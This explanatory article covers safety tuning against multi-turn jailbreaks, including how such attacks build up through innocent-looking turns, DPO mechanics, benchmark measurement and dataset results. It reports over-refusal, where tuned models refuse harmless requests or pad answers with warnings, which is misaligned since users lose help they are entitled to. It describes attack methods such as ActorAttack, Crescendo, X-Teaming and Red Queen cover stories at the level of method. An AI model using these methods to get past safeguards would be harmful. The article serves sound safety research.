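# What safety tuning against multi-turn jailbreaks costs in capability and over-refusal

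## What is safety tuning against multi-turn jailbreaks, and what can it cost?

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get harmful help from a chat model over several messages, most of which look harmless on their own. Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training works much less well when a request is spread over several messages than when it is made directly. Several research groups have therefore turned to safety tuning, which means training a finished chat model further so that it stops giving harmful help, and have used examples aimed at multi-turn attacks. The tuned models usually resist these attacks better, but many also score lower on tests of ordinary ability or refuse harmless requests.

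As a harmless example of the attack, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. If a user asks who the murderer is, the model refuses. Another user asks for a list of the characters, then where each was on the night of the murder, and then whose account the later chapters contradict. A book club might ask any of these questions, but the answer to the last one gives away the ending.

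The last message in a multi-turn jailbreak depends on the earlier messages for its meaning, and its wording looks nothing like the question the model learned to refuse. The model has also already given several helpful replies, so another one is the natural continuation. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to an earlier finding that safety training changes a model's behaviour almost entirely in the first few tokens (words or fragments of words) of a reply. A reply that opens with a refusal tends to stay a refusal, but one that opens compliantly continues much as it would in a model without safety training. An attacker therefore only has to bring the conversation to a point where a compliant opening comes naturally. In the paper's tests, two small open models, before any extra tuning, gave safe replies in only 59.9% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and 46.1% (Qwen3-8B) of attacked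 conversations, averaged over five test sets.

### Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and DPO

The simplest kind of safety tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers by raising the probability it assigns to each successive token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. When SFT is used for safety, the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals or safe alternatives.

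A preference pair includes an example of what to avoid, which SFT data does not. It consists of one conversation with two replies, and training should make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In safety work, the chosen reply is typically a refusal and the rejected reply a harmful answer. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of data from the same 1,680 safe multi-turn dialogues. They used the dialogues unchanged for SFT, then collected harmful answers to the same queries as the rejected replies for the preference pairs.

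The older way to learn from pairs takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to score replies, then adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning until its replies score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, without the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss:

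$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for $y_l$. The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set.
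- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ after prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

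So $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities since training began, and the loss depends on the replies only through these two changes.

For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and the reference start out identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen reply, the refusal, might have risen by 2 and that of the rejected reply, the harmful answer, fallen by 3. The difference is 5, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and the loss drops to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The refusal is now about seven times as likely as before and the harmful answer about one-twentieth as likely, which is what a developer wants.

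If the log-probability of the chosen reply instead falls by 3 and that of the rejected reply falls by 8, the difference is again 5. The DPO loss depends only on this difference, so it is again 0.474. But the chosen reply, the refusal, is now twenty times less likely than before training, and the harmful answer is about 3,000 times less likely. The probability they lost has gone to replies outside the pair.

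This follows from how Rafailov and colleagues derive the method. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between two reward scores. A normalising term that would take a lot of computation then cancels, which is why DPO needs little compute, but the loss also no longer depends on the absolute level of either score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that this is the wrong target for refusals, because a developer wants a refusal to be likely in absolute terms, and DPO does less to raise its probability as soon as a gap opens between the two replies.

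The second case in the example also occurs in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability shifted from refusals to harmful replies. They traced most of the damage to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. Once a chosen reply starts to lose probability, it seldom recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen replies that became less likely in the first pass over the data kept losing probability in each of the next three passes.

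A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which keeps the chosen reply from becoming less likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter model this way on questions about financial filings. Even with the remedy, the training mostly taught the model what to avoid. The chosen replies stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the gap that opened between chosen and rejected replies came from the rejected replies becoming less likely.

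### From single requests to whole conversations

In these formulas, $x$ can be any length. It is one request in single-turn data, but in multi-turn data it is the whole conversation up to and including the latest user message, and the model learns to reply to all of it. In the detective novel example, a single-turn pair would consist of a refusal and a reply naming the murderer, both following the bare question. A multi-turn pair would have the same two replies, but they would follow the list of characters, the whereabouts and the innocent-looking third question.

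With multi-turn data, the developer must also decide which of the model's replies to train on. Ma and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, reward only the last reply and treat everything before it as context. They reason that early turns are innocuous, and that rewarding those replies too would teach the model to defend where defence is easy.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that good results on single requests guarantee nothing about conversations without further assumptions. Two models can have the same loss on single-turn pairs while one gives no unsafe replies in a conversation and the other gives one at every turn. Small failure rates also accumulate. If no unsafe reply has occurred yet and each turn has at least a probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of at least one in $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. A rate of at least 5% per turn therefore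 means at least about a 40% chance over ten turns.

Single-turn data can still help. Li and colleagues find that its effect should carry over to multi-turn attacks when the training requests have the same intent as attackers' conversations and the suppression is strong enough to survive the change of context. Their method, token-level TRACE (unrelated to another method from the same year with the same acronym), trains only on single requests. It had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and multi-turn attack that they tested. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge rules to have drawn out harmful content.

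### What the tuning can cost

Safety tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so it can reduce general capability, meaning accuracy on tests unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic, coding or factual knowledge. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning. This is probably because only a few replies to a mathematics problem are correct, so accuracy falls when training shifts probability away from them.

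The loss can vary widely between tasks. Yuan's model lost 0.55 percentage points at extracting three fields from a passage, 3.52 points at writing structured commands for a software tool, and 30 points at sorting queries under five fixed labels. Yuan used no safety data, so these figures don't measure the effect of safety tuning, but they show that an average over several tests can hide a large loss on one of them.

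Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a term that once had a broader meaning. Wiktionary dates its first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who meant the whole gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A 2017 article by Yudkowsky, listed as further reading in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, treats the burden of alignment as extra development time.

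Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, then measured such a tax on language models. They put a long prompt of fourteen example conversations, all polite and helpful, before coding tasks. Small models wrote much worse code with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote noticeably better code. A prompt is a very light intervention, as they acknowledge, and more intensive ones might still reduce capability.

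Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for an effect of training. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and translation. Mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from removed much of the loss. The term now usually has this narrower sense of a loss of general capability caused by alignment training, which doesn't include refusals.

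Refusals have to be measured separately from capability because a model can keep all its knowledge and still decline to share it. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers report it as the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. Models are most likely to over-refuse boundary-safe prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues give the example of a question about what methamphetamine does to the human body, which some tuned models refuse even though a student, a parent or a nurse might well ask it.

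Safety tuning may also make the answers a model does give less useful. They may be vaguer, more hedged, or padded with warnings, which multiple-choice tests and refusal counts would not detect. To measure this, Ma and colleagues scored the quality of whole conversations on a ten-point scale. With one version of their defence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 6.20 to 5.21, while its average accuracy on six capability tests fell only from 66.3% to 65.8%. Part of the drop in quality came from new instructions to assess the user's intent before replying, which lowered the score to 5.81 before any training. The same defence raised Qwen3-8B's score from 6.08 to 6.96, so safety tuning does not always make answers less useful.

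Over-refusal makes a model less useful, and it also makes it harder to tell whether a defence works. A model can resist multi-turn jailbreaks because it recognises where a conversation is heading, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. The attack success rate falls in both cases, so a lower rate alone can't distinguish between them.

Lu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, a method that trains directly against harmful answers. On the model Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 62% to 12%, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose slightly, from 74.26% to 74.58%. But the tuned model refused 85% of the prompts in one set of harmless requests, while the original had refused under 6%. When they tuned the model with their own method, X-Boundary, the same attack succeeded 16% of the time and the model refused 15% of the same harmless prompts. Judged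 only on the attack and the knowledge test, the gradient-ascent model would look better than the X-Boundary model.

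## How are the benefit and the costs measured?

Studies of safety tuning usually report a model's attack success rate (ASR), over-refusal rate and accuracy on a few capability tests, both before and after training. Researchers measure each of these in different ways, so the same model can have very different scores in two papers.

### How researchers produce an attack success rate

To measure an attack success rate (ASR), researchers start with a list of harmful goals, often from a public collection such as AdvBench or HarmBench. An attack method turns each goal into a conversation, the model being tested replies, and a judge (now usually another language model) checks whether the replies contain harmful content.

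The test attacks may resemble the training data. Lu and colleagues trained on conversations generated by ActorAttack, which was also one of their three test attacks. The training set was filtered to remove goals that overlap with HarmBench, but it still shared a style of attack with the test. Ma and colleagues include a harder set, MHJ, of 537 human-written conversations that differ from their training data in both goals and style. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies in 38.0% of the MHJ conversations, compared with 54.5% of those built from AdvBench.

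The turn limit matters because small failure rates accumulate over a conversation, so a ten-turn test will find more failures than a five-turn one. Allowing more tries has the same effect. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, reports success within one try and within ten, and treats the difference as a separate result. If every try had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some goals fail every time, but a one-try ASR still understates how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

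Another choice is whether the attacker reacts to the model. Ma and colleagues fix the user's messages in advance, so only the model's replies are new. Lu and colleagues do the same for two attacks, ActorAttack and RedQueen. For a third, Crescendo, they have GPT-3.5-turbo write each message in response to the tuned model's last answer.

Replaying scripted attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the detective novel example, the third question relies on the list of where everyone was on the night of the murder. If a tuned model declines to give that list, the third question is sent anyway and fails. A person would rephrase the request for the list or try another way to identify the murderer. The script therefore tests whether training has blocked one particular sequence of questions, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge attackers who adapt as an open limitation. However, replays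 send every model the same messages, which makes small differences between models easier to detect.

### How much judges disagree

Multi-turn attacks often end in replies that are hard to classify. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a study of how such attacks work, points out that a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful intermediate information. Attack papers use different criteria for whether that counts as a success. When *MT-JailBench* counted only the successes on which three judges agreed, ASR fell substantially for some attacks. The largest drops were for two attacks whose own papers used permissive yes-or-no judges, so part of the apparent gap between attacks came from the judges.

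Even judges that use the same scale can have different cut-offs. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as unsafe. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) also used a five-point scale but counted 4 and 5 as harmful. A reply rated 4 would raise the attack success rate (ASR) under the second rule but not the first.

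To check how far judges agree on individual replies, Ma and colleagues collected verdicts from six outside judges on 3,738 conversations with one of their tuned models. They then calculated the φ coefficient for each pair of judges. This is a correlation for yes-or-no verdicts that equals 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when their verdicts are unrelated. Every pair had a positive but only moderate correlation, and even judges of the same type differed on many replies. They conclude that nobody should treat an ASR from a single judge as ground truth.

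Their tables show that the choice of judge can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). On CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations, Llama-Guard-3 rated 97.4% of the untuned Llama model's conversations safe, while StrongREJECT rated 42.4% safe. The ASR is therefore about 3% with the first judge and 58% with the second.

Ma and colleagues argue that such shifts move all methods together and leave the ranking essentially unchanged. This broadly holds for their best defence's lead over its competitors, but not for every comparison with the untuned model. On the AdvBench conversations, GPT-5-mini rated the DPO-tuned Llama model safer than the original (61.6% against 54.5%), while the other five judges rated it less safe.

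Two judges can also report similar totals while disagreeing about which attacks worked. *MultiBreak* measures this disagreement as the share of attacks counted as successes by at least one judge that are counted by only one. If one judge finds 60 successes in 100 attacks, another finds 50, and they have 40 in common, then at least one judge counts 70 attacks as successes and only one judge counts 30 of those. The disagreement is $30/70$, or 43%, although the two ASRs are only ten percentage points apart.

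Another problem arises when the judge that scores the attacks also helps make the training data. Lu and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to select the harmful answers that their methods train against, and then to judge two of their three attacks. If the classifier consistently misses some kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both the training and the score. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their results with five judges that were not used in training.

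### Tests of over-refusal

Nearly all the over-refusal figures in these comparisons come from five sets of harmless prompts. Most of the prompts are boundary-safe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the sets, XSB, which includes a boundary-safe prompt about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Who wrote them | Possible verdicts on a reply |
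|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | Full compliance, partial refusal, full refusal |
| OKTest | About 300 | People | Refused or not |
| OR-Bench | About 300, from a pool of some 80,000 | Language models | Direct answer, direct refusal, indirect refusal |
| PHTest | About 300 | An automatic pipeline | Refused or not |
| XSB | 340 | Language models, with corrections by people | The same three as XSTest |

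The three figures of about 300 are estimates based on Lu and colleagues' results, which are mostly multiples of a third of a percentage point. Other studies use different sets of prompts from the same benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, so its rates are not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues'.

The results also depend on who wrote the test prompts. Lu and colleagues found that training on harmless prompts written by a language model helped much more on OR-Bench and PHTest, which are synthetic, than on the two hand-written sets. A developer who reported only the synthetic tests would overstate how well the training works.

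Refusals are hard to count because many replies neither refuse outright nor answer the question. For XSB, Yuan and colleagues read the replies themselves and classified the unclear ones as partial refusals. This class includes replies that refuse first and then answer, as well as replies that misunderstand the question. DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 2.7%, so counting partial refusals more than triples its over-refusal rate.

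For OR-Bench and XSTest, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to classify the replies and counted both direct and indirect refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of training refusals affects over-refusal, told its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information. If such replies didn't count, a model could lower its over-refusal score by replacing "I can't help with that" with a page of general advice.

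These tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 5,914 harmless prompts from public over-refusal tests and gave them to six recent models, counting a refusal only when two judges from different model families agreed. The models refused almost nothing in the older tests. Those tests can still detect a large increase in refusals after tuning, as they do for the small open models in most of this research, but they can no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones.

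For multi-turn defences, the larger problem is that all five tests use single prompts. Harmless users also send messages like the early turns of an attack. A model that learns to refuse these messages will have a lower ASR, but it will also refuse harmless users in the middle of a conversation, which single-prompt tests can't detect. Lu et al. and Ma et al. both train on conversations but measure over-refusal on single prompts.

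Two newer tests do use conversations. Yuan and colleagues built MS-XSB from 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a magical world, with 20 prompts in each. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 96% of the single prompts in XSB, but complied with only a little over 60% of the prompts in MS-XSB. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because many of the prompts are safe only within their scenario, and the model sees the scenario's description only at the first turn. After that it gets only the new prompt and up to four of its own recent replies, from which it has to infer that the user is still talking about, say, a magical world. The prompts within a scenario are also independent of one another, so the conversations don't build towards a goal as an attack does.

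CarryOnBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is closer to real use. It starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, and simulates 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. After the first reply, the simulated user may explain the purpose, object to a refusal, rephrase the request or just say "I see". Each request has a checklist of about 18 items of information that a harmless user needs, and coverage is the share of it that the model has provided. Across 14 models, coverage was 10.5% to 37.6% after the first reply. When the user explained the purpose in later turns, coverage over the whole conversation reached 37.0% to 75.2%.

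A first refusal is often temporary, and a single-prompt test gives the same score to a model that answers after an explanation and to one that never does. But the conversations in CarryOnBench start with the suspicious request, whereas a model trained against multi-turn jailbreaks is more likely to refuse wrongly late in a conversation that started innocently. A direct test of this would follow the steps of a real attack but end with a harmless question. In the detective novel example, the reader would ask for the characters and their whereabouts, and then ask which of them has the funniest lines.

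### What the capability tests can detect

Four capability tests appear most often. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, and it mainly detects lost knowledge. GSM8K has 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems that take several steps, so it also detects calculation errors. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems and is scored by running the model's code, so one wrong character can make an answer fail. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, 198 of them in its most widely used version. Lu and colleagues use GPQA for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

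A multiple-choice test may not give the model a chance to refuse, because testers often only compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. A model that would refuse to discuss a virus in conversation can still pick the right letter in a question about it.

The test format can hide even more of safety training's effect on capability. A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Ma and colleagues score capability without the template, so the model continues plain text. They state that such scores are largely insensitive to safety training, which mostly affects how the model starts a reply in the chat format.

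As the previous section described, the defence's instructions lowered the quality of the Llama model's conversations even before any training. But the model's listed scores on all six capability tests are identical to two decimal places with and without the instructions, because the tests bypass them. The scores therefore measure the model without the instructions, while users would always encounter it with them.

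Ma and colleagues take the flat scores as a sign that the underlying capabilities are intact. This is reasonable, since a model that still answers correctly when prompted in plain text has not lost the knowledge in training. But users only benefit from knowledge that the model is willing and able to give in a chat, and measuring that requires the chat template. Running each test in both formats would show whether a loss lies in what the model knows or in how it replies.

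After SFT on safety data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 71.2% to 63.8% on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' tests, while the same model lost only about one point after similar training in Ma and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different training data and settings, so the test format is only one possible reason for the gap. The format can vary even within a single paper. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses the chat template to test its tuned models on MMLU but not on several other multiple-choice tests.

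### When a difference is larger than chance

A test is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent items it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. At 85% accuracy, GSM8K has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/1319}=0.0098$, or about one percentage point. The smaller tests are much less precise:

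| Test | Items | Example score | Standard error (points) | Value of one item (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 68% | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 85% | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| XSTest | 250 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 198 | 50% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 60% | 3.8 | 0.6 |

A drop of two points on HumanEval is about three programs, and could easily be chance. Attack sets can be even smaller. Lu and colleagues' Crescendo rates are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 attacks. If they did use 50, the difference between gradient ascent (12%) and X-Boundary (16%) in the previous section is two attacks.

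When two models take the same test, it is better to compare them item by item. Suppose a model solves 1,121 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems before safety tuning and 1,095 afterwards, a drop of 2.0 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the drop could well be chance. But both scores come from the same problems, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the set happened to be easy or hard, which affects both models alike. What matters is how many problems changed from right to wrong, $b$, and how many from wrong to right, $c$:

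$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 46 problems changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the paired standard error is 0.6 points. The 2.0-point drop is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 113 had changed from right to wrong and 87 from wrong to right, the drop would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.1 points and the evidence much weaker. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two accuracies, so researchers need to publish the item-by-item results or at least the two counts.

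Ma and colleagues give a 95% interval for every score, which many papers do not, but they compare the intervals as if each model had been tested on different items. On MHJ with Qwen3-8B, their defence has a safe rate of 75.2% and a competing one 70.9%. Because the intervals overlap, they do not treat either as better. Both were tested on the same conversations, so a paired comparison might have shown a difference. On capability, their intervals of about one point on the six-test average rule out a large loss for most methods, but they could miss a smaller loss that a paired comparison might detect.

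Neither kind of standard error accounts for variation between training runs. Training again with the examples in a different random order would produce a somewhat different model, and measuring the difference requires repeated runs.

### A model that refuses everything

A model that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would have a perfect ASR of 0% in a test with 200 attacks. Its MMLU accuracy might not change at all if the testers scored it by comparing letter probabilities in plain text. Only the over-refusal test would reveal the problem, because the model would refuse all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

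As a less extreme example, suppose 60% of attacks succeed against the original model, which also refuses 6% of harmless prompts, and a developer makes it refuse half of all messages at random. The ASR halves to 30% and over-refusal rises to 53%, but the new model is no better at recognising attacks. More generally, if the original ASR is $A$ and the original over-refusal rate is $O$, refusing a random share $r$ of messages gives an ASR of $A(1-r)$ and an over-refusal rate of $O+(1-O)r$. A defence that has learned to recognise attacks should have a lower ASR than this baseline at the same level of over-refusal.

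In Lu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the gradient-ascent model refused 85% of PHTest prompts. Random refusals at that rate would have cut Crescendo's success rate to about 10%, slightly below the 12% that gradient ascent achieved. The X-Boundary model refused 15% of the prompts, and random refusals at that rate would have left Crescendo's success rate at about 56%. The measured rate was 16%, so X-Boundary must have made the model better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

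The calculation is rough because it assumes that one refusal ends an attack, and its result depends on which harmless prompts are used. The gradient-ascent model refused 58% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and random refusals at that rate would give an ASR of about 27%. By this test, gradient ascent did teach the model something about attacks.

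## What did the developers of multi-turn training data report?

In 2024 and 2025, five research groups published training data or methods for defending against multi-turn jailbreaks. Each group ran an automated attack against a model, kept the conversations in which the attack succeeded, and obtained safe replies to replace the harmful ones. Each group introduced its attack and its defence in the same paper, so the main test usually used the same attack that had produced the training data.

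### Two datasets from 2024

Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, built the earliest of these datasets, RED QUEEN GUARD. In their attack, the user pretends to be stopping a harm that someone else is planning. They combined 40 such cover stories with 1,400 harmful actions from 14 categories to produce 56,000 conversations. For training, they took 20 successful attacks from each combination of cover story and category, which gave 11,200 preference pairs. The rejected reply in each pair is Llama-3.1-70B's harmful one. The chosen reply comes from Llama-3.1-405B, which they instructed to explain why the action is illegal and to relate its answer to the user's supposed job or relationship.

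They tuned three models with DPO and tested them on 5,539 conversations outside the training data. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's reply to GPT-4's.

| Model | ASR before and after (%) | MMLU-Pro before and after (%) | AlpacaEval before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 1.2 | 48.3 → 48.3 | 27.8 → 26.0 |
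| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.9 → 1.3 | 55.1 → 55.1 | 34.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.2 → 0.1 | 64.5 → 64.2 | 32.0 → 32.1 |

Jiang and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate below 1%, but only the largest model's rate is that low. They give the same starting rate for the 8B model as they give elsewhere for an older version, Llama-3-8B, so that row may compare two different models.

The developers' claim that safety tuning preserved capability holds for the two tests they ran, but they did not test arithmetic or code. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so changes of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

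The ASR result applies only to cover stories that the model had been trained against, because the training data included all 40 of them. A model could score close to 0% by refusing whenever a user claims to be stopping someone else's plan. Such a model would also refuse a teacher who had overheard a real threat, and nobody tested harmless conversations of that kind.

Jiang and colleagues also tried adding about 11,500 pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preference data. The 70B model's ASR then fell only to 26.0%, compared with 1.3% without the extra pairs, and its capability scores were about the same. The researchers suggest that the two sets of pairs gave the model conflicting signals. The added pairs came from HH-RLHF's harmlessness subset, so the experiment does not show the effect of adding ordinary chat data.

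Shortly afterwards, *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *LLMs Know Their Vulnerabilities*) introduced the attack ActorAttack and a dataset made with it, SafeMTData. ActorAttack opens with innocent questions about a person or thing connected with the harmful goal. From 600 goals, Ren, Li and colleagues made the 1,680 dialogues that Lu and colleagues later reused for X-Boundary. A judge model found the first harmful reply in a successful attack, and another model wrote a refusal to replace it.

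They used the dialogues for SFT, and for each one they added two ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench is a set of chat questions with follow-ups, and a judge model scores the answers out of ten.

| Safety dialogues | ASR (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 77.94 | 66.51 | 58.54 | 6.61 |
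| 500 | 34 | 75.51 | 66.75 | 55.49 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32 | 73.31 | 66.94 | 52.44 | 6.0 |

Ren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The fully tuned model solved 61 fewer GSM8K problems than the original, a drop too large to be due to chance. It also wrote ten fewer correct programs on HumanEval, but that difference might be due to chance because the test is so small. Its MMLU score did not fall, so reporting only MMLU would have made the model look undamaged.

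Almost all the protection came from the first 500 dialogues. The other 1,180 lowered the ASR by two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the GSM8K score fell another 2.2 points and the HumanEval score another 3.1.

The ordinary chat data from UltraChat, rather than the refusals, may have caused some or all of these losses. The mixing ratio was fixed, so the amount of UltraChat data grew with the safety data, from about 1,000 examples to about 3,360. Ren and colleagues did not train a model on UltraChat alone, so their results don't separate its effect from that of the refusals.

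In a later test, SafeMTData protected a model against two attacks known in 2024 but gave no visible protection against a stronger one from 2025. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData themselves. The tuning reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%. But their own attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 91.8% of the time against the tuned model, compared with 85.5% against the original.

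Persistence explains part of X-Teaming's success. ActorAttack normally makes three attempts at each goal, with up to five turns per attempt. X-Teaming used ten different plans per goal, with up to seven turns per plan, and rewrote messages that went badly. In a smaller test without the rewriting, X-Teaming succeeded against the SafeMTData model on 70.7% of goals with ten plans and 97.6% with forty.

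### A larger dataset with a control group

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to produce a much larger training set, XGuard-Train, with about 30,000 dialogues based on 10,000 harmful goals and averaging about five turns. They replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. They then fine-tuned models on 14,000 of the dialogues together with Tulu-Mix, which is ordinary instruction data. They give the mixing ratio as 1:2, which probably means two ordinary examples for each safety example, as with SafeMTData.

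They trained one model on the ordinary data alone, the control that Ren and colleagues lacked, and another on Tulu-Mix plus SafeMTData.

| Model | Training data | X-Teaming ASR (%) | ActorAttack ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-Mix only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 65 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 65 | 57 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 65 | 59 | 28 |
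| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tulu-Mix only | 79.2 | 21.4 | 74 | 70 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 | 73 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 | 74 | 63 | 33 |

The X-Teaming figures for the two safety-tuned Llama models come from the paper's text. Its results table lists much higher figures, 93.7% with SafeMTData and 52.2% with XGuard-Train, but marks them as results of a stronger attack that uses fifty plans per goal. The control's 80.5% has no such mark, so the lower figures from the text are probably the fair comparison. An attacker with fifty plans would still succeed against the XGuard-Train model about half the time.

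Each dataset worked best against the attack that produced it. On both Llama and Qwen, XGuard-Train gave the lowest attack success rate for X-Teaming, and SafeMTData gave the lowest for ActorAttack. How well a dataset protected against the other attack depended on the model. XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate against Llama but barely changed it against Qwen.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that XGuard-Train preserves general capability, and report similar trends for Qwen. The Llama results support this conclusion, except for those on GPQA, which are little evidence for or against it. GPQA questions have four options, so scores between 24% and 28% are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

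The claim is wrong about Qwen's arithmetic. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 63%, a drop of about 90 problems, which is far more than chance would explain. The control had the same kind of ordinary data, so the safety dialogues are the most likely cause.

The fall to 33% with SafeMTData is harder to interpret. The same model's score on MATH, a test of harder mathematics, rose from 15% to 19%, which would be strange if it had lost half its arithmetic ability. It may have written its answers in a format that the GSM8K scoring did not recognise. The amount of ordinary data may also have contributed. At a fixed ratio of ordinary to safety data, SafeMTData's 1,680 dialogues would be mixed with only about 3,400 ordinary examples, compared with about 28,000 for XGuard-Train.

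All six models also appear to start from base models, which have had no chat training. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding safety dialogues to a model's first chat training. Tuning a finished chat model could affect capability and over-refusal differently.

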